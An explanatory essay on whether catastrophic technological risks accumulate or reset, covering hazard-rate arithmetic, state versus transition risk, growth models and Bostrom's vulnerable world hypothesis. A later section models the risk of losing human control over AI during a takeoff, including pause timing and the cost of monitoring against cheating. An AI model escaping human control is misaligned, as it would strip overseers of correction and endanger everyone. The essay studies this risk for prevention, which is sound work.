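# Do catastrophic risks accumulate across successive technologies or reset with each one?

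## What it means for risk to accumulate or reset

Since 1945 humanity has acquired nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, cyber weapons and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence, all of which could do damage on a world scale. Some people who study these dangers think they accumulate, so that a world with four such technologies is at greater risk than a world with one. Others treat each technology as a separate risk that depends little on how the earlier ones turned out. Researchers also disagree about whether the treaties, agencies and expertise that people built to protect against one technology help against the next.

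The danger of nuclear war remained after laboratories learned gene synthesis, the making of DNA to order from a written sequence. But at least one method of protection against nuclear weapons doesn't work for viruses. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Inspectors can therefore measure how much a country holds and look for a shortfall. They can't do this with a virus, because it copies itself, so a thief can take a few drops from a laboratory freezer without leaving a noticeable shortfall and grow any amount from them. In this case, risk accumulated in the sense that the old danger persisted, and reset in the sense that at least one method of protection had to be developed again.

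The debate grew out of Cold War fears. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote of destroying mankind "as we now can", in a passage that Philosophy Now's *Whats The Worst That Could Happen* reprints. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan called the period when a civilization can destroy itself, and may or may not learn to limit that power, the "time of perils". Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 and later compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the subject to general readers.

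### Global and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or wrecks the world economy for years. The exact threshold is a matter of choice. Bostrom sets it at the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Title 6 of the U.S. Code (Domestic Security), in a part that Congress enacted in 2022, gives no number and covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

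An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The American statute's definition covers only extinction. Most people in the field use a wider one because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), extinction alone leaves out a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence for good, and a totalitarian regime that takes lasting control of the whole world. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", alongside Bostrom's. A drawback of the wider concept, Greaves notes, is that people living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, so they could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened.

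Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was a much greater loss than the step from peace to 99%, because it takes away all later generations as well. The two kinds of catastrophe also differ in what people can learn from them. Humanity could survive a global catastrophe, perhaps several, and change its ways, but an existential catastrophe happens at most once, and no one can apply the lesson afterward. Humanity therefore has to learn how to prevent one from near misses, smaller disasters, or experience with other technologies.

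### Hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on the statistics of falls, stresses that this is a rate and not a probability. The hazard rate relates to total risk roughly as speed relates to distance. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H.

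To get from H to the chance of survival, cut the period into very short intervals. If the hazard rate is h, the chance of getting through an interval of length Δt is about 1 − hΔt. Getting through the whole period means getting through every interval, so the chances multiply, and as the intervals shrink the product becomes

S = e^(−H),

where S is the survival probability. The chance of catastrophe in the period is 1 − e^(−H).

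If the hazard is 0.1% a year for a century, the cumulative hazard H is 100 × 0.001, or 0.1, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.1), about 9.5%. This is slightly less than 10% because a first catastrophe can happen only once, so if it happens in year 30 it can't also happen in year 70. Over a thousand years at the same rate, H is 1 and the chance is 63%.

The formula can also convert a forecast for a long period into a yearly hazard, which helps in comparing forecasts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of prediction) gave a 9% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median expert gave 20%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) builds on these figures. Spread evenly over the 78 years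 from 2022 to 2100, they come to hazards of about 0.12% and 0.29% a year. The second digit of each hazard means little, but the conversion shows that a yearly risk of a fraction of a percent, which sounds negligible, adds up to a frightening risk over the century.

A positive hazard does not make catastrophe certain in the long run. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner state in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that indefinite survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard, H, stays below some finite limit however long the period. Suppose the yearly hazard is 0.1% in the first century and halves in each century after that. H then approaches 0.2 but never exceeds it, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82%. If the hazard stays at 0.1%, or falls too slowly, H grows without limit and that chance is zero.

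### What "accumulate" can mean

In its weakest sense, "risk accumulates" means that the total probability of catastrophe grows over time. This is true of any hazard whose yearly risk stays above some fixed positive level, including natural ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural events threaten humanity's existence at a rate below one in 870,000 a year. At that upper limit, the chance over a million years is 68%. Accumulation in this sense therefore doesn't show whether the arrival of a second dangerous technology made matters worse.

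A stronger claim is that the yearly hazard itself rises as technologies arrive. Hazards from separate sources add. If nuclear weapons bring 0.1% a year and engineered pathogens bring another 0.1%, the world faces 0.2%, and the chance of catastrophe over a century goes from 9.5% to 18%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* models biotechnology this way, with new biotechnology adding an "annual peril rate" to the ordinary risk of dying once it exists. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) likewise reports that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably increase further over the coming decade. But the hazard does not have to rise with each new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat it as depending on the whole state of technology, and the same state can include both a widespread ability to engineer pathogens and the ability to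 spot new diseases early and make vaccines. We need evidence to determine whether the net effect is to raise or lower the hazard.

The strongest claim is that the dangers worsen one another, so that one technology is more hazardous because another exists. Software that helps a novice design a pathogen, for example, adds to the biological danger. If two technologies would each carry a 0.1% annual risk alone but carry 0.3% together, the extra 0.1 percentage points come from their combination, and an analyst who studied each technology separately would miss them. The mathematician John von Neumann made a related point about remedies in 1955. He thought the parts of technology were so intertwined that suppressing one especially obnoxious form would not resolve the crisis.

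These meanings are easy to confuse. The U.S. Code requires expert estimates of "cumulative" catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, which seems to mean risk added up over time. A few lines later, it contrasts assessing risk "cumulatively" with assessing particular threats, and there the word means risk added up across threats.

### What "reset" can mean

"Reset" can mean that the old danger fades before the new one arrives. Some dangers may behave like this, if they come from introducing a technology (transition risk) rather than from living with it (state risk). Intuitions differ sharply about which kind dominates. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter imagined a thousand years without growth. The model under discussion implied a constant hazard throughout, but the commenter expected the hazard to drop almost to zero because nobody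 would be inventing anything dangerous. That is hard to accept for nuclear weapons, because a halt to invention would not have dismantled any of the 70,000 warheads held at the peak of the Cold War arsenals. Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." He allows that a period of vulnerability can close once a good enough defence exists, but suspects that there may never be one for nuclear weapons.

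"Reset" can also mean that each new technology brings a new risk, unrelated to earlier ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find this assumption in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, where every risky experiment carries its own chance of ending everything. Such risks still accumulate in the weak sense. Five technologies that each carry a 2% chance of catastrophe when introduced, and no danger afterwards, give a total risk of 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%, almost the same as a century at 0.1% a year.

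"Reset" can also mean that learning how to prevent harm starts again from zero with each technology. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models an AI laboratory whose safety research builds a stock of knowledge, measured by how many times it halves the hazard. Knowledge from work on one model continues to protect against later, stronger ones. In Gan's main scenario, the final model needs 5.8 halvings to meet a regulator's limit, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research. If none of that knowledge transferred, the laboratory would have to build it again for every new model.

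The same arithmetic applies across technologies. In an invented example, a technology carries an unprotected hazard of 0.8% a year, and decades of treaties and safeguards halve it three times, to 0.1%. A new technology then arrives with the same unprotected hazard. If all the protection transfers to it, the world faces a total risk of 0.2% a year and an 18% chance of catastrophe over the next century. If only one of the three halvings transfers, the figures are 0.5% and 39%. If none does, the risk is 0.9% a year until people build new protection, and 59% over the century if they never do. The old technology's hazard is the same in all three cases, so most of the risk in this example depends on how much protection transfers.

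A person can consistently accept one of these senses and reject another, as Bostrom does. He treats each invention as a fresh gamble, in which "we reach into the urn anew", but denies that old dangers fade. He credits survival so far to luck more than to care or wisdom. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are willing to grant that technology has raised the yearly hazard up to now, but they argue that a richer world will spend more on safety and may bring the hazard down. In the 2025 version of their paper, they add that where a risky technology already exists, further development can lower the danger by speeding up solutions to it.

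Some of these meanings do conflict. If each technology is a strictly independent gamble, the dangers of one cannot worsen those of another, and protection cannot carry over from one to the next, since either would make the later gamble depend on the earlier one. Few authors mean independence this strictly. Bostrom's argument requires only that past luck does not make the next technology safe.

### Carry-over, and how to tell it from resemblance

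Carry-over means using rules, organizations, skills or norms developed for one dangerous technology to reduce the danger of a later one. For example, a legislature can extend a licensing duty from radioactive material to dangerous microbes. An organization can take on a new technology with the staff, budget and legal standing it already has. A specialist who spent years verifying cuts in warheads might design checks on data centres. Norms are harder to identify precisely, but revulsion at one kind of weapon could make scientists unwilling to work on another.

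General capacities are a looser case of carry-over. Disease surveillance detects natural outbreaks, laboratory leaks and deliberate attacks by much the same means. Doctors built most of it to fight natural epidemics rather than a dangerous technology, but it counts as carry-over when governments strengthen it against one such technology and it then helps against another. Hopes for a safer future depend heavily on such capacities. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries, partly because cheap detection, barriers and sterilization would make civilization immune to biological threats.

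Bostrom is less hopeful that modest measures can provide broad protection. Background checks on laboratory staff, or a rule that only a few monitored firms may synthesize DNA, would protect against a limited set of inventions. He argues that a general ability to stop any invention that put mass destruction in the hands of individuals would require real-time surveillance of everyone. If he is right, the measures societies can most easily accept are the least likely to protect against later technologies.

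A claim that a safeguard carried over from one technology to another needs two kinds of evidence. The first is a traceable link, such as a copied clause, a transferred budget or people who moved between the fields. Resemblance is not enough, because two agencies may have similar powers only because their founders faced similar problems, and a proposal may borrow a famous name without borrowing anything that works. The second is a reason to think that the inherited safeguard reduced the danger, such as an attempt that it stopped or a clear difference between places that had it and places that lacked it.

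Many candidates pass only the first part. The 2022 American law puts pandemics, nuclear war and emerging technologies under one assessment, and the U.S. Code requires one strategy for supplying food, water and shelter after a catastrophe, whatever its cause. The text links the dangers, but it does not establish whether the strategy would keep people alive, and the exercise that the law prescribes could give only a first indication. Other claims show a fall in danger but no transfer. Bostrom says that only nine states have nuclear weapons partly because of treaties and efforts against their spread. If he is right, nuclear rules reduced nuclear danger, but it does not follow that they reduced the danger from pathogens.

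Some parts of a single institution can also carry over to a new technology when others do not. Uranium accounting relies on the material being scarce and unable to multiply, so it fails for viruses. A duty to declare facilities or a right to visit them at short notice does not depend on scarcity, and negotiators could include either in an agreement about laboratories.

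## Risks that last and risks that pass

State risk is danger that lasts as long as a technology exists and the world is exposed to it. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing a technology and ends once the technology is established. Bostrom drew the distinction in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called transition risk "step risk". The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits him with originating the distinction but also points to a 2013 forerunner by the philosopher Nick Beckstead.

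State risk is a chance of catastrophe per year, so a world that spends twice as long in a dangerous state faces twice the cumulative hazard. For example, if nobody can deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit by 2030 than by 2029. There is therefore always some reason to leave a dangerous state sooner. Transition risk is a chance per step, so in the simplest case, taking the same steps over twice as many years leaves the cumulative hazard unchanged. According to the EA Forum entry, there is no general reason to hurry or delay a dangerous step, because the right pace depends on what makes that step dangerous.

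One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that all development stops tomorrow while everything already built stays in use. Whatever danger remains is state risk.

### Four hard cases

By this test the danger from nuclear arsenals is a state risk, meaning that each further year of exposure adds to the total risk. The yearly hazard can vary. It rises in a crisis, and governments can lower it without any new invention by dismantling warheads or taking missiles off alert.

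Most of the danger from publishing a dangerous virus's genome is state risk, even though publication takes only an afternoon and so resembles a transition. The file stays available, and somebody could use it twenty years later. The risk can grow even if nobody learns anything more about the virus, because more people buy machines that make DNA.

The genome also raises the question of whether the danger lies in knowing how to make something or in having made it. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft of the growth model tied risk to production. In the forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader defended this choice, arguing that understanding synthetic biology harms nobody, whereas many laboratories producing exotic organisms might. The same reader thought AI could be different, because once people know how to build a dangerous system, it may not matter whether they build one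 or a hundred. The answer affects how easily a danger can pass. A country that gives up its plutonium can do little with what its physicists know. With a virus, knowledge accounts for more of the danger because the materials are easier to get.

A software flaw that the manufacturer can patch creates a temporary state risk, which begins when an attacker finds the flaw and ends when the last exposed machine has the patch. But programmers keep introducing new flaws. If attackers find twelve serious ones a year and each stays open for a month, on average one is open at any time, so the overall risk persists even though each flaw is temporary.

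The first training of a more capable AI is the best candidate for a pure transition risk. Developers don't know all the properties of a new model until they have trained it, and a harmful one might act before they find out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk, along with work in a frontier virology laboratory. But even if the training goes well, the model may do harm at any time in the years after developers put it into use. Forecasts of the risk from "AI" usually cover both training and use, which is one reason people who agree on the total can disagree about whether the risk will pass.

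### Vulnerabilities that open and close

Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as "opening and closing". A vulnerability opens when a discovery makes devastation easy to cause. It stays open until protection becomes reasonably affordable or technology regresses so far that people can no longer do the damage.

Losing technology is a poor way to escape a risk, even apart from the harm it would do. In a thought experiment that Bostrom calls "easy nukes", anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In the worst version, society disintegrates until nobody can build a bomb, and the vulnerability closes. But the survivors would remember the method, and their descendants could use it as soon as they relearned how to make sheet glass and generate electricity. If the method were forgotten, new research in nuclear physics would lead people back to it. Bostrom's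 point that nobody can un-invent a technology is strongest here, because even a collapse might only suspend the danger.

Not every dangerous invention adds a permanent hazard. A state risk lasts only while exposure lasts, and exposure can end even though the knowledge remains. For example, instructions for attacking a computer system can circulate for decades after everyone has installed a patch that blocks the attack.

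Bostrom also describes a world that is "stabilized" against a vulnerability, where policing or international control prevents the catastrophe although no technical defence exists. Such a world is less secure than one with a defence that removes the vulnerability, because the danger returns if the institutions fail.

### A worked example

Suppose that three technologies arrive 30 years apart, starting in year 0, and that each adds a lasting hazard of 0.1% a year. The world then faces a hazard of 0.1% a year for 30 years, 0.2% for the next 30 and 0.3% for the 30 after that. The cumulative hazard, H, is 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.18, which gives a 16.5% chance of catastrophe. If nobody invents anything dangerous in the following 90 years, the hazard still stays at 0.3% a year, so H for that period is 0.27 and the chance of catastrophe is higher, at 23.7%.

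If each technology instead carries a single 3% risk on arrival and none afterwards, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.97^3, or 8.7%, in the first 90 years and zero in the next 90.

The gap in the first 90 years comes from the choice of 3%. With an arrival risk of 5.8%, both worlds would have the same 16.5% chance of catastrophe in that time. People in year 90 who knew only that total could not tell whether the next 90 years would bring a 23.7% risk or none. They would also need to know whether the danger came from the technologies' arrival or their continued existence. They could then decide whether to get rid of the three technologies, which would remove all the remaining danger in the world of lasting risks and have no effect on risk in the other.

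### Progress through dangerous states

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model in which all risk is state risk and there is no safety policy. They represent the world's technology as a single number, A, which rises without limit. The hazard rate depends only on A. It is always above zero and may rise or fall as A grows.

Since technology passes through each level once, the total hazard can be added up level by level instead of year by year:

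H = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA,

where δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A and v(A) is the speed at which technology passes through that level. Dividing by the speed accounts for the time spent there. If a stretch of development takes 50 years at a hazard of 0.2% a year, it contributes 0.1 to H. At double the speed it takes 25 years and contributes 0.05.

In this model, such an acceleration lowers total risk because the world spends less time exposed to the hazard, but it can look like a mistake to the people living through it. If the hazard is rising and a burst packs ten years of progress into one, the world skips most of a decade of exposure, but the yearly hazard also jumps, and people at the time could reasonably blame the burst.

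This helps only if the total hazard is already finite, which in this model requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough as technology advances. Otherwise catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration can't prevent it, though a permanent one might. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly hazard is 0.1 divided by A. If A equals the number of years since the start, the hazard in year t is 0.1/t, and the total from year 1 onwards grows without limit, though very slowly. If A equals the square of the number of years, the hazard is 0.1/t², the total is 0.1, and the chance of surviving forever is about 90%.

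Stagnation is the opposite extreme. If technology stops at some level, the hazard stays fixed at that level's value and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again. They write that with enough repetitions, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable. If each repetition carried a 10% risk, for example, seven would bring the chance of catastrophe to 52%.

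"Certain" here means certain over an unlimited future. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches one half after 693 years; at 0.001% a year, it takes more than 69,000 years. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries could accept the whole argument and still prefer to stop at a fairly safe level.

The result also depends on the assumption that only technology changes the hazard. A world that stopped inventing could still reduce its arsenals and improve relations between the great powers. In the forum discussion, the reader who defended tying risk to production suggested that people who expect safety under stagnation may be imagining a world where the economy stands still while work on safety continues. Such a world could survive if that work reduced the hazard fast enough.

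The model also gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that, if progress has raised the hazard up to now, speeding it up on the basis of this model alone would mean relying on a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They give a reason only when they add a richer world's spending on safety to the model.

### When development itself is the danger

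Stagnation looks very different if the danger comes from developing new technologies. To represent this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on speed as well as level. Without policy, the equation is

hazard rate = c · A^α · v^ζ,

where c is a constant and v is again the speed of development. The exponent α determines whether later technologies are more dangerous to introduce than earlier ones. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how strongly the hazard responds to speed. If the world develops twice as fast, the yearly hazard is multiplied by 2^ζ, but each stretch of development takes half as long, so the total over that stretch is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

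The table applies this to a stretch of development that carries H = 0.1, a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, at normal speed.

| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | H for the stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | unchanged | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.07 | 6.8% |
| 1 | 2 times as high | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 0.14 | 13.2% |
| 2 | 4 times as high | 0.20 | 18.1% |

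Faster progress therefore lowers total risk if the exponent ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is exactly 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. When ζ is 1, the risk from each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are under way. When ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous run at the same time than one after another. This could happen if running them in sequence lets researchers learn from each result before trying the next thing, or if regulators can examine only so many proposals a year. Nobody has measured ζ for any dangerous technology, and there is no reason to think it is the same for virology as for AI.

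Jones's "Russian roulette" model is the case where ζ is exactly 1 and α is −1. The hazard is then proportional to v/A, the growth rate of technology, so every doubling of the technology level carries the same risk. If that risk is 3%, three doublings carry a total risk of 8.7%, whether they take 50 years or 500, and thirty-three carry 63%. Similarly, the danger in Russian roulette depends on how many times a player pulls the trigger, not on how long he waits between pulls. Slowing growth therefore doesn't reduce the total risk of reaching a given technology level, but stopping growth prevents any further risk. Under some assumptions about how people value consumption, Jones finds that the best policy is to halt technology at a finite level.

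Stopping and slowing down therefore have to be judged separately. With pure transition risk, a complete halt is always safest, because the world never takes the remaining steps. A slowdown that only postpones those steps may leave the total risk unchanged, and it raises the risk if ζ is below 1. With pure state risk, a halt at a dangerous level is the worst choice over the long run.

The real world presumably has both kinds of risk, and the December 2025 version of the paper addresses the combination more directly. In it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the growth rate that minimizes total risk and conclude that it "is typically positive and may easily be high". If the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments, faster growth lowers state risk but raises transition risk, so the safest growth rate can be finite. The safest rate stays above zero as long as there is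 any state risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes the passage on this trade-off.

To see why, suppose the world would take 100 years to reach lasting safety at its normal speed. Along the way it faces a state hazard of 0.1% a year and a transition hazard that is also 0.1% a year at normal speed, with ζ = 2.

- At normal speed, H is 100 × 0.2%, or 0.2.
- At double speed the journey takes 50 years, the transition hazard rises to 0.4% a year, and H is 0.25.
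- At half speed the journey takes 200 years, the transition hazard falls to 0.025% a year, and H is again 0.25.

Normal speed is the safest here. If the state hazard were a quarter as large, half speed would be the safest. The safest speed approaches zero as the state hazard does.

2PM takes the paper as a case against slowing down in general, writing that risk "is outrun". The model supports a narrower claim, that zero growth is never safest if there is some state risk and the future is safe once humanity reaches it. In the example above, a world moving at double speed would reduce its risk by slowing to normal speed. Whether the actual world is above or below its safest speed depends on hazards that nobody knows well.

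### Objections to a single dial

People can speed up some technologies and hold back others, but the analysis above treats technology as a single quantity that speeds up or slows down as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise this objection themselves, noting that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace of research.

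They also give a case where an unbalanced acceleration is fatal. The hazard is the level of dangerous technology, (1 + t)^k, multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks over time, (1 + t)^−2. If k is 0.5, the hazard falls as (1 + t)^−1.5, so the total hazard over all time is finite and indefinite survival is possible. If people speed up the dangerous technology so that k is 1.5, but the safety factor shrinks no faster than before, the hazard falls only as (1 + t)^−0.5. It still approaches zero, but so slowly that the total is infinite and the chance of indefinite survival is zero.

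The safety factor could stand for anything that takes calendar time however fast technology advances, such as negotiating a treaty. Some people think AI has this structure. A commenter in the *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* discussion cites two arguments for it. Wei Dai argues that a safe general AI is harder to build than an unsafe one and gets less effort, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that work on an unsafe one is easier to divide among many people. If either is right, general growth speeds up the danger more than the protection, and the argument for speed is much weaker for AI, the risk that worries people most.

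Another objection is that much human-made danger may not be state risk. The EA Forum entry argues that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks are typically state risks, human-made risks are associated with transitions, and human-made risks are by far the larger share in Ord's estimates. The second premise is weak, because nuclear arsenals are human-made and their danger persists, as does most of the danger from a published genome. A forecast that attributes most of this century's risk to future technologies shows when the danger will start but not whether it will end.

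The commenter who expected a halt in growth to bring the hazard close to zero started from Ord's figure of about 19% for human-made existential risk over the next hundred years. Removing AI and unforeseen technologies, and reducing the figure for engineered pandemics, left between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell replied in May 2020 that the larger figure mostly reflects things Ord expects to happen later in the century. He guessed that most of the current hazard comes from existing sources such as nuclear stockpiles and climate instability, so if it is, say, 1% per century, stopping growth might lower it to 0.8%. He gave these numbers only to illustrate "most". He also agreed that the real hazard depends partly on experiments that might go wrong, which the model left out.

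Both could be right, since a halt might avoid most of the risk that Ord expects this century and still leave 0.8% per century in place. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe would reach one half after about 87 centuries. Whether a halt is a good choice depends on how dangerous the avoided technologies would have been and whether they would eventually have made the world safer.

Accepting the logic of state risk doesn't settle whether faster progress is desirable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) with an informal version of their point that faster progress shortens exposure, but Bostrom disliked rapid progress in computer hardware. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of online reading notes on the book, a big reason was that he judged the state risks of waiting without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it.

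### Two models of pacing AI

In late 2026 Li Gan applied the distinction to proposals for slowing AI down. Gan's models cover a "takeoff period" that begins with AI able to automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is, in the main, a loss of human control over AI. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the monthly hazard in a form equivalent to

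λ = (h + k · v) · e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard of having a model of the current capability in use, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, v is the speed of the gains, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. The step term is proportional to speed (Jones's assumption again, an exponent of exactly 1), so the total step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and reduces total step hazard only through what safety researchers learn in the extra time. A pause stops step hazard but not state hazard.

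In the main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, so H = ln 4, or about 1.39. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios. They are that group's judgments, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range and also reports results for 25%, where H is about 0.29. Gan's own assumptions are that the hazard is split equally between state and step hazard, and that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which the full-speed path covers in about three months.

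The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on how H is split between state and step hazard. Suppose the laboratory moves at half speed throughout and safety researchers learn nothing in the extra time. If all the hazard were step hazard, the chance of catastrophe would stay at 75%. With an equal split, the state half of H doubles while the step half stays the same, and the chance rises to 87.5%. If all the hazard were state hazard, it would rise to about 94%.

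Delay helps in these models only because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of safety research at the usual level of effort cuts the hazard of every later AI model to about 36% of what it would have been. A year's pause at the very start therefore adds less than 0.02 to H while the laboratory waits, but lowers the rest of H from 1.39 to about 0.49. The chance of catastrophe falls to around 40%. That figure is another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce it, so the fall isn't evidence that a pause would work. Gan says nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

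If their assumptions hold, the models can show how the timing of a pause affects risk. An early pause adds little risk because the AI system in use is still fairly safe. Late in the takeoff, the laboratory would have to wait with a much more dangerous system.

A paused world also changes over time, unlike the stagnant world in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Companies keep installing chips during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a country that secretly broke the agreement could advance. In Gan's example, a rival that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader if it cheated at the beginning of the pause, but less than six months if it cheated after two years. As that time shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive to deter cheating, and in the example its cost exceeds the benefit of cooperating after about 19 months.

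The assumption about step hazard favours speed more than any other. If developers who hurry skip tests, or train the next model before they understand the last one, each unit of capability is more dangerous when it comes quickly. The exponent would then be above 1, and slowing down would make each step less dangerous even if safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time.

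## Whether each new technology is an independent draw

In Jones's "Russian roulette" model, every doubling of technology carries the same risk, regardless of what earlier doublings brought. Bostrom's urn model starts from a similar picture. Each ball is a possible invention, which researchers can draw out but nobody can put back. White balls are beneficial, grey balls are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

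If every new technology carries the same nonzero chance of catastrophe, catastrophe is certain in the long run. But if earlier inventions and institutions make later technologies safer, humanity may survive indefinitely, even though some possible technologies would be catastrophic.

### The case for a vulnerable world

The worry predates the urn metaphor. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early version to a speech that the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

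Bostrom bases his argument on "easy nukes", a thought experiment in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard had found such a method in 1933, when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why, and so spread the secret. A government that banned nuclear physics would have to close university departments, and the students it expelled would try to guess the reason. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Once the method was known, the police could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy a city, because any large population includes a few who would do it out of ideology, greed, delusion or curiosity.

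Nuclear bombs turned out to need scarce materials, which Bostrom puts down to luck. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so energy is not what makes bombs expensive. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium dust, whose inhabitants have never seen a fire. A chemist there who learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sands alight, and the fire might spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but if it works, the inhabitants would be living in a vulnerable world with no reason to suspect it.

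These examples show that a black ball could exist without anyone knowing. They don't show how likely that is, and Bostrom doesn't claim that they do. His exact hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make devastation "extremely likely", unless it has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

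- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national security interests are involved.
- People and governments have varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

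Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean a global catastrophe that kills at least 15% of people or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. He notes that 15% is more than double the combined share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes in policing and government, and he thinks a disaster on this scale would be enough.

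The argument for expecting devastation then has three premises:

1. People go on developing technology.
2. If they do, they will reach capabilities that make devastation extremely likely in the semi-anarchic default condition.
3. The world stays in that condition.

Bostrom thinks a complete halt to invention is unrealistic and would be so harmful that it could itself count as an existential catastrophe, so he sees little hope of avoiding the conclusion by making the first premise false. The second premise is the vulnerable world hypothesis. He considers its truth an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Governments could make the third premise false, so he says the hypothesis doesn't imply that civilization is doomed.

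He also gives a looser version, in which the urn only has to contain one black ball. This would be much less alarming if nobody ever drew that ball. Nielsen thinks most possible technologies will never be discovered, because there are far too many combinations of matter and information to search. The exact version avoids this problem by including the claim that people will reach the dangerous capabilities, but this stronger claim needs more support.

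It is hard to see what evidence could settle the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Nielsen points out that even a cheap invention that wiped out humanity wouldn't show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even without stronger government. He regards the two as ends of a continuum and thinks most technology enthusiasts assume the friendly end without arguing for it.

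### Four versions of the urn

In the simplest version, each new technology is an independent draw with the same chance of being black. This is a natural reading of the metaphor, but it implies that no invention protects against a later one.

Another possibility is that the dangerous balls lie deeper in the urn. Bostrom says the urn is presumably "highly tubular", because people have to invent some things before they can reach others, and no society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes. If more advanced technology gives people more destructive power, the chance of a black ball rises with each draw. The order of invention alone doesn't imply this, because some of the best protective technologies may also come late.

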